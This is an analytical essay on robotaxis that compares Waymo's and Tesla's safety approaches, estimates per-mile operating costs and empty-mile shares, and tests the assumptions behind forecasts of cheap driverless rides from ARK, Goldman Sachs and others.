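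Waymo assesses safety at three levels, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025): the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour on the road, and the operation of the service. Backup brakes are part of the architecture, and taking every car off the freeway overnight is part of operations. A company that sells the car to a private owner loses much of the operational level, unless it keeps control of the car, as Tesla has with the Cybercab.

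Simulation supplies much of the evidence about rare events. In the simplest kind, engineers replay a recorded drive, but the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. Waymo says it needs simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts, so that braking early changes what the driver behind does next. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles a week and uses an AI system called the Critic to find bad driving in simulation and on the road. But a simulator only contains the hazards that people or models have put in it.

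The company making a safety case stands to gain from it and chooses which evidence to include. Waymo judged its cars ready to carry the public on freeways, and only months later they began driving into closed lanes. A safety case is therefore most useful when outsiders can inspect it and the company has said in advance what would make it withdraw the cars.

### The "false summit" dispute

The last of the ten lessons Waymo published in August 2026 was that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it. Waymo did not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* pointed out that Tesla was the obvious target.

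Waymo argues that human supervisors hide problems. A driver who waves another car through at a four-way stop, or nudges the accelerator when her own car hesitates, ends a stand-off without noticing, so the company doesn't learn whether the car could have resolved it alone. Other people may also behave differently when they see an empty driver's seat. On this view, a company can collect billions of supervised miles without encountering some of the situations that matter most.

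Waymo also objects to "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried the approach and found that it didn't meet its safety bar. He noted that a car can't undo a mistake, whereas a person can ask a chatbot to try again.

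Waymo, which makes these arguments, has the most driverless experience and also the most to lose if Tesla is right. Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants would favour its own head start. Waymo's claim is also narrower than it sounds, because its cars drove millions of miles with people at the wheel before it took them out. The companies disagree about whether a product built for owners to supervise can develop into a driverless one, or whether a company has to design the car and its safety systems for driverless operation from the start.

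The main argument for Tesla is that it can learn from far more driving than Waymo can. Tesla's customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with FSD by February 2026, so an event that happens once in 10 million miles would have come up about 820 times, compared with about 27 times in Waymo's driverless miles. Tesla trains one shared model on data from its customers' cars and does not need a detailed map of each city, so an improvement learned in Ohio should help in Texas. Supporters argue that if the model generalises, Tesla could quickly overtake Waymo by extending driverless service to cars already on the road.

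In August, Electrek saw no clear evidence that this was happening, and complained that FSD updates often made some things worse while improving others. At that point, Tesla had driven only about as many driverless miles in total as Waymo drives in a day. Tesla's taxis now run without monitors in Austin, and its whole fleet covers about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times as many as six weeks earlier, according to IT之家. The claim that a system developed from driver assistance could never drive alone now looks wrong.

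Waymo claimed that such a system couldn't operate *safely* without a driver, and Tesla's taxis have not settled whether that is true. They have run for less than a year, inside zones that Tesla chooses, with staff who can drive them remotely. Enthusiasts have also found parts of the enlarged Austin zone where they couldn't get a ride.

Crash rates would settle much of this, but Tesla would first have to publish its driverless miles by month, city and software version, separately from miles with monitors. It would also have to list every crash, including those with a remote driver in control. Human drivers on streets like those in Tesla's zones might have 10 to 15 injury crashes in 10 million miles. Four or fewer over the same distance would be good evidence that Tesla's taxis are safer, and two or three would match Waymo's rate. At the fleet's current pace, Tesla could collect another 10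 million miles in about six weeks.

Tesla's first months in each new city would test whether its model generalises. If it does, the taxis should crash about as rarely in Tampa as in Austin from the start, on the same software and without months of local preparation. If each city needs its own long period with human monitors, Tesla's data advantage matters less than its supporters think.

The most revealing comparison would be between Tesla's taxis and private Teslas on the same Austin streets. If owners there still take over to avert danger every few hundred miles, while the taxis rarely need remote help and rarely crash, there are two possible explanations. Many of the owners' interventions may be unnecessary, in which case their cars are closer to driving unsupervised than one would infer from the logs. Or the taxis may benefit from something that private cars lack, such as newer software,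 cleaner cameras or remote staff. Tesla has the data to find out which explanation is right.

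## What does a driverless mile cost today?

Taking the driver out removes the largest cost of a taxi ride. The company still has to buy, charge, clean, repair, insure and park the car, and pay remote staff to assist it, including for the miles it drives without passengers. No company has published the full costs of a driverless service, but outsiders can calculate some of them and guess at the rest well enough to show which matter most.

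A driven mile is any mile the car covers, and a paid mile is one with a paying rider aboard. The empty-mile share, *e*, is the fraction of driven miles without a rider. Fares have to cover those miles too, so:

cost per paid mile = (vehicle price ÷ lifetime miles + energy + cleaning + repairs + insurance + depots + remote staff + overhead) ÷ (1 − *e*)

Everything in the first bracket is a cost per driven mile. If half the miles are empty, each paid mile has to cover the cost of two driven miles.

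### The driver's wage

If a driver costs $25 an hour and the car averages 20 miles an hour, the driver costs $1.25 per mile driven. Level 2 software doesn't reduce this, because someone still has to watch the road, and the company also has to pay for the software. A safety monitor in the passenger seat costs as much as a driver. The software may get ten times better over several years without saving any wages, and then the company saves the whole $1.25 per mile once it sends the car out without a driver or safety monitor.

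Replacing the driver with a remote worker can also save nothing. If the worker costs $30 an hour and watches one car, that is $1.50 a mile, more than the driver cost. The cost falls to $0.15 a mile if the worker watches ten cars, and to $0.03 with fifty. Nearly all of the saving comes from reaching ten cars, and going from ten to fifty saves only another $0.12 a mile.

Waymo has published enough to estimate what its remote staff cost. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which at $30 an hour comes to about $353,000, or $0.09 a driven mile. The cost per mile would be less than half that if the cars were always moving at 20 miles an hour, but they spend much of the day parked or charging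 and averaged only about eight miles an hour over the whole week. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and Waymo presumably pays them less. If the overseas staff cost $10 an hour, the total falls to about $0.06 a mile.

These assistants seem to have little to do most of the time. Hubbard found that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, four million miles a week would produce about 117 stops an hour, or one every 36 minutes for each of the 70 assistants. The count may leave out questions that staff answered while the car kept moving, and some of the assistants deal with police and crashes instead.

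But a company needs enough remote staff for its busiest hours. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo had 829 cars in the area, and cars were asking remote staff for confirmation before going on. If every car had sent one request in the same ten minutes, and each request had taken two minutes to answer, 70 assistants would have needed 24 minutes to clear the queue. Cars in other cities would have had to wait as well.

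Outside California, companies keep these rates secret. Markey's office asked seven of them, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Tesla's rate would be especially useful for estimating costs. The company told the office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, and someone steering one car can't help another at the same time.

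### The rest of a driven mile

The table gives a rough cost for a service like Waymo's that uses new vans. It assumes that each van covers 170 miles a day, as Waymo's cars do in California, and lasts 300,000 miles, or about five years.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per driven mile | How well outsiders know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $75,000 over 300,000 miles | $0.25 | Price estimated, lifetime secret |
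| Energy | 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile at $0.20 each | $0.08 | Well |
| Cleaning | 25 minutes a day at $25 an hour | $0.06 | Secret |
| Repairs and tires | $350 a month | $0.07 | Secret |
| Insurance and claims | Few claims, with a margin for a very large one | $0.03 | Estimated from claims |
| Depots | $250 a month | $0.05 | Secret |
| Remote staff | 70 on duty, half of them overseas | $0.06 | Estimated from staff numbers |
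| Total before overhead | | $0.60 | |

The guesses about undisclosed costs could easily be wrong by half, but the vehicle matters more than any of them. The $75,000 is an estimate for the Ojai, a van that the Chinese company Geely builds for Waymo. It comes from Gary Black Tracker (2026), an account that reposts an investor's estimates. The same account puts Waymo's older converted Jaguars at $150,000 to $200,000 or more. Waymo hasn't published a price for either vehicle.

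New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) reports that Waymo puts the cost of its latest driving equipment at under $20,000 a vehicle, less than half the cost of the previous version. The investor's estimate for the Ojai's sensors and computers, $24,000, is close to that. His estimate for the Jaguar's equipment, $100,000 to $125,000, is harder to believe, because it implies that Waymo cut the cost by about four fifths, and Waymo would probably have said so. If the old equipment cost about $45,000, a Jaguar would cost about $120,000 including the equipment.

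That makes a Jaguar cost $0.40 to $0.67 a mile over 300,000 miles, and raises the total in the table to between $0.75 and $1.02. Most of Waymo's cars are still Jaguars. In August 2026, Waymo had about 300 Ojais carrying customers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

A taxi driver cleans the car between rides, and her presence also discourages people from making a mess, as King (2026) points out in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. A driverless company has to pay someone to clean its cars at a depot. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a Waymo depot worker who had found human faeces, and worse, in the back seat. The wages for cleaning are small when spread over 170 miles a day. If someone soils a car early on a Saturday evening, it also misses its best hours for fares, and the table leaves out that loss.

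The safety record affects the cost of a driverless mile through insurance. If a property damage claim costs $10,000 and an injury claim $100,000, the few claims against Waymo in the Swiss Re study that Jang describes come to about $0.01 a mile over 25.3 million miles, compared with about $0.13 for human drivers. But a single $10 million verdict during those miles would have added $0.40 a mile. Nobody knows yet how often such verdicts will happen, so an insurer has to charge for the possibility. The $0.03 in the table covers ordinary claims and one such verdict every 500 million miles.

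Some evidence from China suggests that insurance premiums fall as a safety record grows. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter results, puts the premium for its newest taxis at about 40 percent of the premium for a human-driven taxi, down from about 50 percent in 2025.

The $0.60 leaves out overhead, which includes engineers, maps, customer support and the cost of opening new cities. How much overhead adds to the cost of each mile depends almost entirely on the size of the fleet. Waymo's 4,000 cars drive about 240 million miles a year, so every $100 million of annual overhead adds $0.42 per mile. With 100,000 cars, the same overhead would add less than $0.02.

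### Empty miles

In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, so a cost of $0.60 per mile driven comes to $1.15 per paid mile. For a Jaguar, the cost is between $1.44 and $1.96. If Waymo still had a person in each car at $25 an hour, that would add $2.40 to each paid mile, because Waymo would have to pay them for the empty miles too.

A quarter earlier, 41.1 percent of Waymo's miles were empty, and the same van would have cost $1.02 a paid mile. Waymo's miles in California rose 18 percent from one quarter to the next, although it gave slightly fewer rides. By Hubbard's figures, the cars drove about 3.9 empty miles per ride, up from about 2.8, and the average ride was 4.25 miles long.

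Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* follows the same filings from August 2023 to the end of 2025, over 86 million miles. California divides a taxi's miles into those spent waiting for a request or moving to a better place to wait, those spent driving to a pickup, and those spent carrying a rider. In the first month, only 36 percent of miles had a rider. That share rose as the service grew, then stayed at 55 to 57 percent from the middle of 2025. The share spent driving to pickups fell steadily, probably because a larger fleet is more likely to have a car nearby. The miles with no request rose and fell without a trend, and these are the miles that jumped by 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

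Part of the reason is that a taxi company buys enough cars for its busiest hours. Suppose a city needs 1,000 taxis at six on a Friday evening and 250 at four in the morning. The extra 750 cars have to drive out from the depot before the rush and back after it. During the rush, most people are going the same way. A car that takes someone from downtown to a suburb at six will probably find few people there who want to go downtown, so it drives back empty. Between rushes there is too little demand for all the cars, so the company must either park them, which may leave riders waiting longer, or send them to wherever it expects the next request.

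Waymo seems to favor short waits and few refusals. It served 95.5 percent of ride requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. A fleet that refused more rides at peak times, such as Friday at 6 p.m., would need fewer cars and could keep them busier.

Removing the driver also makes it cheaper to have spare cars. At the end of 2025, a Waymo car waited about 18 minutes between dropping off one rider and setting out for the next. At $25 an hour, a driver would cost $7.50 for that wait, but an empty car costs little to leave standing. An extra empty mile also costs less than the average $0.60, because it uses electricity, tires and some remote assistance but requires no extra cleaning or parking space. Hubbard found that remote assistance rose with miles driven, whether or not anyone was aboard.

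The cars also have to recharge. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) estimates that a Jaguar driving continuously in a city uses up its battery in about six hours and then needs around an hour at a fast charger. Waymo's San Francisco cars have relied mostly on one depot in the southeast of the city, so a car that runs low on the western side has to cross town without a passenger. In a simulation with New York taxi records, a fleet that considered each car's battery level when deciding where to send it made at least 10.5 percent more profit than one that didn't. The first fleet would, for example, recharge a car early if it was near the depot.

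The rise in the third quarter may be partly temporary. Waymo was adding cars through a slow July and August and preparing to serve new areas. It had also planned for far more customers. Parameter's *waymo deploys next gen robotaxis as company targets one million weekly rides* gives the target of a million for the end of 2026, and by the autumn Waymo was giving little more than half that many. If the fleet has simply grown faster than demand, the empty-mile share should fall once demand catches up. We can't tell from the filings which of these causes mattered most.

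Abdelhalim cites a 2019 estimate that Uber and Lyft drivers cover more than 40 percent of their miles without a paying passenger. Waymo's share was about the same in the spring of 2026 and somewhat higher in the summer. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that central control of a driverless fleet reduces empty driving, although in theory it should, since the company can see every car and every request at once. Waymo also has to pay for its cars and their parking all night, whereas an Uber driver provides her own car and goes home after the rush.

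Carrying strangers together would spread the cost of a mile over more fares. Waymo's cars carried about 1.4 passengers per trip throughout the period Abdelhalim studied.

### Fares and losses

Passengers haven't yet seen the saving from removing the driver. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports average San Francisco fares collected by Obi, an app that compares ride prices:

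| Service | Average fare | Person at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | No |
| Uber | $17.47 | Yes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | Yes |
| Tesla | $8.17 | Yes, a safety driver |

Waymo, the only service without a driver, was the most expensive. The gap had narrowed since Obi's June 2025 survey because Waymo had lowered its prices while Uber and Lyft had raised theirs. Fares depend on what people will pay as well as on costs, and a company with more customers than it can serve has no reason to undercut its rivals. Some riders may also pay extra to travel alone.

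Tesla's low fare doesn't show what driverless travel costs, because its cars in the San Francisco area had human safety drivers when Obi (2026) collected the prices. Tesla charged an average of $1.99 a kilometre, or $3.20 a mile. If its safety drivers cost $1.25 for each mile driven and 45 percent of the miles were empty, their wages alone took up about $2.27 of the $3.20. Axios thinks Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. Customers waited longer for Tesla's cars than for those of the other three services.

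Waymo's fares look high enough to cover the running costs of its cars. A $19.69 fare over 4.25 miles is about $4.60 per paid mile, or $2.40 per driven mile including empty miles. This is a rough match because the fare is from San Francisco and the distance is an average for California, and taxes and payment fees reduce what Waymo keeps. But even if the table's $0.60 is too low by half and the car is an expensive Jaguar, the fare still covers the cost of running it.

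The company's losses must therefore come mostly from overhead. Alphabet doesn't publish separate results for Waymo, but includes them in a division called Other Bets, along with those of other businesses such as internet access. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. The division lost $7.51 billion in 2025, according to Parameter. If Waymo accounted for only half of the latest quarterly loss, that would still be about $20 for each of the 50 million or so miles its cars probably drove. Electricity, cleaning and replacing worn-out cars can't cost nearly that much. Research, new cities and cars that aren't yet earning fares probably explain most of the loss, and Waymo is betting that a larger fleet will spread these costs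 over enough miles. Investors put $16 billion into the company in February 2026.

Two Chinese companies say they have broken even on individual cars. Pony.ai says that its newest taxis in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now bring in more than they cost to run. Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) notes that this calculation excludes head-office research, the cost of starting up in new cities and expansion abroad. Pony.ai had revenue of $44.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $68.7 million. If each of its 2,768 taxis had earned $10 a day after its own costs, together they would have contributed about $2.5 million over the quarter, compared with operating expenses of $76.6 million. Covering those expenses at that rate would take more than 80,000 taxis.

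Pony.ai's revenue is also a poor guide to what its rides earn. Much of its growth in 2026 came from delivering finished taxis to partners who run their own fleets, and Huxiu warns that this growth could fade if the partners don't order more. Baidu said in late 2025 that its taxis in Wuhan had broken even per car, but it didn't publish the costs behind the claim.

Breaking even on a driverless taxi is in one way harder in China, because drivers earn less. If a driver costs $5 an hour, removing the driver saves only $0.25 per mile driven, a fifth of the American saving. The driverless taxi also has to compete with correspondingly low fares, which it can do only if the car is cheap. Pony.ai cut the cost of the parts in its driving equipment by 70 percent with its latest version, which probably improved its finances more than removing the driver did.

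### A Cybercab in private hands

The same method works for a car bought for personal use, such as the Cybercab at $29,990 plus $299 a month for its software. Suppose the owner keeps it for five years, drives 12,000 miles a year, and gets nothing for it at the end. A resale value of zero is a pessimistic assumption for most cars, but Cybercab owners need Tesla's permission to sell.

Over 60,000 miles, the car costs $0.50 a mile and the software $0.30. Since the subscription includes maintenance, the main remaining costs are electricity, insurance and cleaning. Charging at home might add $0.05 a mile. There is no established price for insuring a privately owned car without a steering wheel, but $1,800 a year, which is within the normal range for American cars, would add $0.15. With an occasional car wash, the total is about $1 a mile.

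That is close to the $1.15 a paid mile for a driverless taxi before overhead, even though the van in that example costs two and a half times as much as a Cybercab. The van is on the road all day and covers 300,000 miles in five years, so it costs half as much per mile as a private car that covers 60,000. The van loses most of that advantage because it drives some of its miles empty, while a private car has no empty miles if its owner always rides in it.

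The owner pays $0.30 a mile for software so that she doesn't have to drive. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 12,000 miles takes 400 hours a year, so this comes to about $9 for each hour she can spend reading or sleeping. Supervised FSD costs $0.10 a mile at the same mileage, but she has to watch the road the whole time.

These figures depend heavily on how long the owner keeps the car and how far she drives. If she keeps it for ten years and 120,000 miles, the car and software cost $0.55 a mile. If she drives only 6,000 miles a year for five years, they cost $1.60 a mile, because she spreads the price and the subscription over fewer miles.

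## What do forecasts of cheap driverless travel assume?

By the estimate above, a new Waymo van costs about $1.15 for each mile with a passenger, before overhead. The best-known forecasts put the figure for a driverless mile at $0.20 or $0.25. Some of these figures are costs to the company and others are prices to the rider, and the lowest ones depend on several improvements happening together.

### Prices and costs per mile

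The most optimistic forecaster is ARK Invest, an American fund manager run by Cathie Wood. It held about 2.76 million Tesla shares in mid-2026, according to Ehsan's *Cathie Wood's ARK Now Sees Tesla at $4,400 a Share by 2031* (2026). In February, ARK's *Tesla Discloses Robotaxi Roadmap For 2026, & More* (2026) estimated that Tesla could charge as little as about $0.25 a mile "at scale", less than a tenth of the price of a ride with a human driver. Tasha Keeney, who directs ARK's research on the subject, explains in ARK's *Autonomous Vehicles* that the company could charge this price and still make a profit. ARK doesn't say when this would happen. Keeney had already given the same figure in *Autonomous Mobility* (2022), and consumer prices have risen by more than a tenth since then.

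The $0.25 is the lowest fare ARK thinks possible, and its model implies a much higher average. EconoTimes' *ARK Invest Assigns 80% of Tesla's 2031 Enterprise Value to Robotaxis* (2026) describes the model, which ARK published on October 19. In the model, Tesla has 8.1 million driverless taxis on the road by 2031 and takes in $753 billion a year from rides, about $93,000 per car. A car that carried passengers at 30 miles an hour day and night without stopping to charge would earn only about $66,000 a year at $0.25 a mile. If each car drove 60,000 paid miles a year, nearly twice as many as Waymo's cars drive in California, Tesla would have to take in about $1.55 a mile.

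Teslarati's *Elon Musk shares incredible detail about Tesla Cybercab efficiency* reported in the first half of 2026 that Musk has said repeatedly that the Cybercab will cost about $0.20 a mile to run, including energy, maintenance, cleaning, depreciation and insurance. ARK estimates the same cost for the Cybercab in 2030, and $0.40 a mile for Waymo's latest vehicle. When Musk unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, he expected riders to pay $0.30 to $0.40 a mile, including taxes.

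Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, expects much less. Its *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (April 2026) puts the American cost below $1 a mile by 2035 for a company that builds and runs its own taxis. This cost of goods sold includes the vehicle, insurance and remote staff, but not corporate overhead such as research. The vehicle's share falls from about $0.35 a mile in 2025 to $0.14, equivalent to a $42,000 car lasting 300,000 miles. Goldman Sachs also assumes that the company keeps 30 to 50 percent of its revenue as gross profit. At a cost of $1 a mile, the fare would therefore be $1.43 to $2.00, above the $0.77 to $1.00 that the bank gives for driving a private car.

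An earlier Goldman Sachs forecast predicted that the cost would fall below $1 by 2030 and to $0.58 by 2040. In *Global AVs*, the bank's full report, Chang, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) explain that they have since changed the model to count empty miles better, which may account for part of the five-year delay. The newer target looks easy to reach, since Waymo's newest van would already cost about $1.02 a paid mile with the 41 percent empty share that the company reported in spring 2026.

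In 2018 Patrick Bösch and colleagues at ETH Zurich published *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, a model of Swiss transport. They estimated that a driverless city taxi carrying one party at a time would cost about 0.41 francs per passenger-kilometre, or roughly $0.67 a mile, including cleaning and fleet management. That was a small fraction of the cost of a taxi with a driver and only slightly less than the full cost of a private car. They expected many people to keep their own cars, because a car is cheap to use once its owner has paid for it. In 2020 Henrik Becker and colleagues applied similar calculations to cities around the world and found that removing the driver saved the most where wages were high.

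Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez of MIT were more pessimistic. In *Autonomous taxis & public health* (2020), they estimated that a driverless taxi in San Francisco would cost riders about $1.60 to $6.00 a mile, compared with about $0.70 for driving an older car, mainly because taxis spend time without passengers and companies would still have to employ people to watch over the cars. Waymo has since shown that a small remote staff can look after thousands of cars, but its cars still drive nearly half their miles empty. Its cost before overhead is now $1.15 to $1.96 a paid mile, around the bottom of their range.

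### How many cars

S&P Global Mobility, an automotive research firm, forecasts sales but not cost per mile. In December 2025 it expected about 85,000 autonomous cars and light trucks to be sold in the United States in 2035, or 0.5 percent of the market, and 375,000 in mainland China. The American forecast may be too low. If Waymo meets its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, it will have added about 16,000 in little more than a year.

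Other forecasts cover driverless taxis from all companies. The consulting firm BCG (2026) expects 700,000 to 3 million worldwide by 2035, while Goldman Sachs expects about 6 million. Berg Insight, a market research firm, forecasts 1.53 million by 2036 (Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*). ARK's forecast of 8.1 million by 2031 covers only Teslas, but it counts every car deployed by then, including any that have worn out.

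These forecasts imply fares far above $0.25 a mile. Berg Insight expects $158.7 billion in fares in 2036, or about $104,000 per car. Goldman Sachs expects a market of about $415 billion in 2035, or $69,000 per car, and *Robotaxis* (Kunde, 2026) reports a similar upper estimate from McKinsey for that year, $430 billion. If each car drove 60,000 paid miles a year, riders would pay about $1.73 a mile in Berg Insight's forecast and $1.15 in Goldman's, both less than an American Uber costs today.

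### Seven assumptions

A fare of $0.25 requires most or all of the following.

| Assumption | What the cheapest forecasts need | Evidence in early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No driver | Nobody aboard or at a remote wheel | Waymo's 271 million driverless miles by June | Shown, in fleets |
| Cheap vehicle | About $30,000 | Cybercab offered at $29,990, with a short record; Waymo's van costs about $75,000 | Partly shown |
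| Long vehicle life | 300,000 to 400,000 miles | Waymo's cars average about 70,000 driverless miles so far | Not shown |
| Few empty miles | About 20 percent | 41 to 48 percent for Waymo in California | Not shown |
| Many cars per remote worker | Up to 100 | About 43 at Waymo, 30 at Pony.ai in some places | Partly shown |
| Wide operating domain | Most cities, freeways and weather | Waymo in about 14 American cities, with little driving in snow | Partly shown |
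| Private owners' cars joining in | Owners hire out cars they aren't using | No owner has done it | Not shown |

Some human-driven taxis last 300,000 miles, but a driverless taxi also has to keep its sensors and computers working that long. At 60,000 miles a year, a car needs more than six years to reach 400,000 miles, and a company may scrap a mechanically sound car before then because its computer can't run the latest software. Owners of Teslas with Hardware 3 already have a version of this problem.

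Forecasters count remote staff in different ways. ARK Invest (2025) assumed ten cars per remote operator at launch and 100 at scale. Goldman Sachs assumes six today and 26 in 2035, fewer than the 43 Waymo had reached by February 2026. The bank may be counting all employees instead of only those on duty. Waymo needs about 290 full-time employees to keep 70 on duty around the clock, which is roughly ten cars per employee.

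ARK's estimates for the United States imply that driverless taxis would be very busy. Keeney says 24 million of them could replace all the miles Americans drive in cities. Americans drive about 2.2 trillion miles a year on urban roads, so each taxi would have to carry riders for about 250 miles a day. Waymo's cars in California carry riders for about 90. ARK also claims, more modestly, that 140,000 driverless taxis could replace all human-driven ride-hailing in the country. That is only seven times as many as Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, but each car would have to be busier than Waymo's are now.

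### Changing one assumption at a time

Reaching $0.25 a mile takes optimistic assumptions, but none of them is absurd. For example, a $30,000 car that lasts 400,000 miles costs $0.075 a mile. Electricity might add $0.03, cleaning $0.02, repairs and tires $0.025, insurance $0.02 and depots $0.015. One remote worker paid $30 an hour to look after 100 cars moving at 20 miles an hour would add another $0.015. The total is $0.20 per driven mile, the same as Musk's figure. If a fifth of the miles are empty, each paid mile costs $0.25 before overhead or profit.

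| Change to the example | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|
| None | $0.25 |
| The company pays a driver or safety monitor $25 an hour | $1.81 |
| The car costs $75,000 | $0.39 |
| The car lasts 200,000 miles | $0.34 |
| 48 percent of miles are empty | $0.38 |
| One remote worker looks after 40 cars | $0.28 |
| One remote worker looks after 10 cars | $0.42 |
| Insurance costs $0.23 a driven mile | $0.51 |
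| 100,000 cars share $1 billion of overhead a year | $0.46 |

Whether the car needs a driver affects the cost far more than any other assumption in the table. If any one of the other assumptions fails, the ride still costs less than driving a private car. But if they all fail, with ten cars per remote worker, the cost rises to about $1.95 a paid mile even without a driver. Adding up the separate increases would give only about $1.26. The total is higher because a more expensive car adds more per mile if it also wears out sooner, and because driving empty for half the miles nearly doubles every cost per paid mile.

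The overhead row is a proxy for the operating domain, because a company that can serve only a few cities has fewer cars to spread its overhead across. Spread over 8 million cars instead of 100,000, the same $1 billion would add only about a quarter of a cent a mile.

The insurance row uses Goldman's forecast, reported by Fortune (2025), that insurance would cost autonomous vehicles about $0.50 a mile in 2025 and $0.23 in 2040. If that is right, insurance alone would take up nearly all of a fare of $0.25 a mile in 2040. The claims against Waymo's cars so far suggest a cost of only about $0.03 a mile, though juries may award more against a large company than against an ordinary driver.

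Private owners' cars aren't in the table because the $0.25 already includes the full price of the car. If owners lent their cars, the company could expand without buying as many. Buying 8.1 million cars at $30,000 each would cost $243 billion. Wood said in August 2026 that an owner who lent her car for about an hour a day could pay it off in two to three years, according to Switzer. For a $30,000 car carrying riders at 20 miles an hour, she would have to earn $1.37 to $2.05 a mile, before paying for electricity, cleaning and Tesla's share. At $0.25 a mile she would earn about $1,800 a year and need more than 16 years, so the payoff time Wood described isn't compatible with a $0.25 fare.

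Owners' cars would also be hardest to rent when a taxi company needs them most. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026) works out when renting private cars lowers a company's costs. The owner's car has to be free long enough to reach the rider, make the trip and come back, and the rent has to be less than the cost of leaving the trip unserved. The company rents first from owners who will accept the least, so each extra car costs it more. Many owners are using their cars in the Friday rush. Most aren't at four in the morning, but the company has idle cars of its own then. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026) models whether people would buy such cars at all.

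### If driverless operation does not arrive

Each of these figures is conditional. ARK's $0.25 is an estimate of what a ride could cost if Tesla can run driverless taxis cheaply in large numbers, and someone who wants to know what rides will cost also has to ask how likely that is. Suppose a ride costs $0.25 if cheap driverless operation arrives and $2.00 if it doesn't. With probability *p* that it arrives, the expected cost is:

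0.25*p* + 2.00(1 − *p*) = 2.00 − 1.75*p*

A 90 percent chance gives an expected cost of $0.43 a mile, and a 50 percent chance gives $1.13. Each increase of ten percentage points lowers the expected cost by about 17 cents, a larger effect than that of most rows in the table. Driving a private car costs $0.77 to $1.00 a mile. The probability has to be at least 57 percent for the expected cost to be below the top of that range, and at least 70 percent for it to be below the bottom.

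Nobody would pay the expected fare of $0.43, though. A city that cancelled a rail line because that fare looked low would end up with either very cheap taxis or expensive ones. Considering only these two outcomes is also too simple now that Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver. Driverless taxis could instead spread but stay at around $1.15. If that has a 60 percent chance, and $0.25 and $2.00 have 20 percent each, the expected cost is $1.14, almost the same as in the even bet, but the most likely result is a moderately cheaper ride.

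ARK's own forecasts for Tesla depend heavily on driverless taxis. In June 2024 it predicted that Tesla's shares would be worth $2,600 in 2029, but only about $350 without driverless taxis, according to Fortune (2024). ARK considered that outcome unlikely and left it out even of its pessimistic case, which was therefore not a worst case. In a later interview with Morningstar, Wood conceded that ARK had been "too aggressive on autonomous mobility". ARK's October 2026 model still puts the shares at about $4,400 in 2031, with 80 percent of the company's projected enterprise value coming from driverless taxis. ARK names a slower rollout, including regulatory delays, as the main risk.

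### Does the missing private car undermine the forecasts?

Forecasts in which private cars become taxis assume that people can buy a car that drives itself without supervision, and nobody yet can. If the software were good enough, Tesla would presumably have released it to its 1.74 million FSD customers. For now, this defeats Wood's claim about owners paying off their cars. It also weakens Goldman's estimate that carmakers could earn more than $50 billion a year by 2035 from software for cars at Levels 3 to 5. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that Level 4 is available only in commercial vehicles today.

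The objection is much weaker against forecasts for company fleets. Goldman's forecast cost of under $1 a mile is for a company that runs its own taxis, and Waymo already runs a service of that kind. ARK's valuation of Tesla doesn't depend on selling driverless software to owners either. Asianet Newsable reported that ARK leaves FSD subscriptions out of its public model because it expects taxi revenue to be far larger.

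ARK's $0.25 forecast depends on a cheap car, so it matters indirectly that consumers can't buy a driverless one. Keeney argues that a software update could make customers' Teslas fully autonomous. She also estimates that Tesla's taxis already cost 35 percent less per mile than Waymo's older ones, partly because Tesla builds its own cars, while Waymo has to buy them and add sensors. If newer Teslas, like those with Hardware 3, turn out to need a new computer or more sensors, Tesla loses part of that advantage.

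The forecasters have good replies on cost, since hardware is getting cheaper quickly, especially in China. Morgan Stanley expects the parts for a Chinese driverless taxi to cost $35,000 to $40,000 in 2027 (Chen 2026, *China's lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market*). Over 300,000 miles, a $37,500 vehicle would reduce the cost per mile from $1.15 for Waymo's van to about $0.91. But American companies can't simply import such cars, because a 2025 rule bars Chinese driving software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

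Lidar was once among the most expensive parts of a driverless car, but its price fell from tens of thousands of dollars a unit in the mid-2010s to a few hundred for some Chinese models. Much of the production volume that lowered the price came from carmakers fitting lidar to cars with driver assistance. Sales of private cars with driver assistance can therefore make driverless taxis cheaper.

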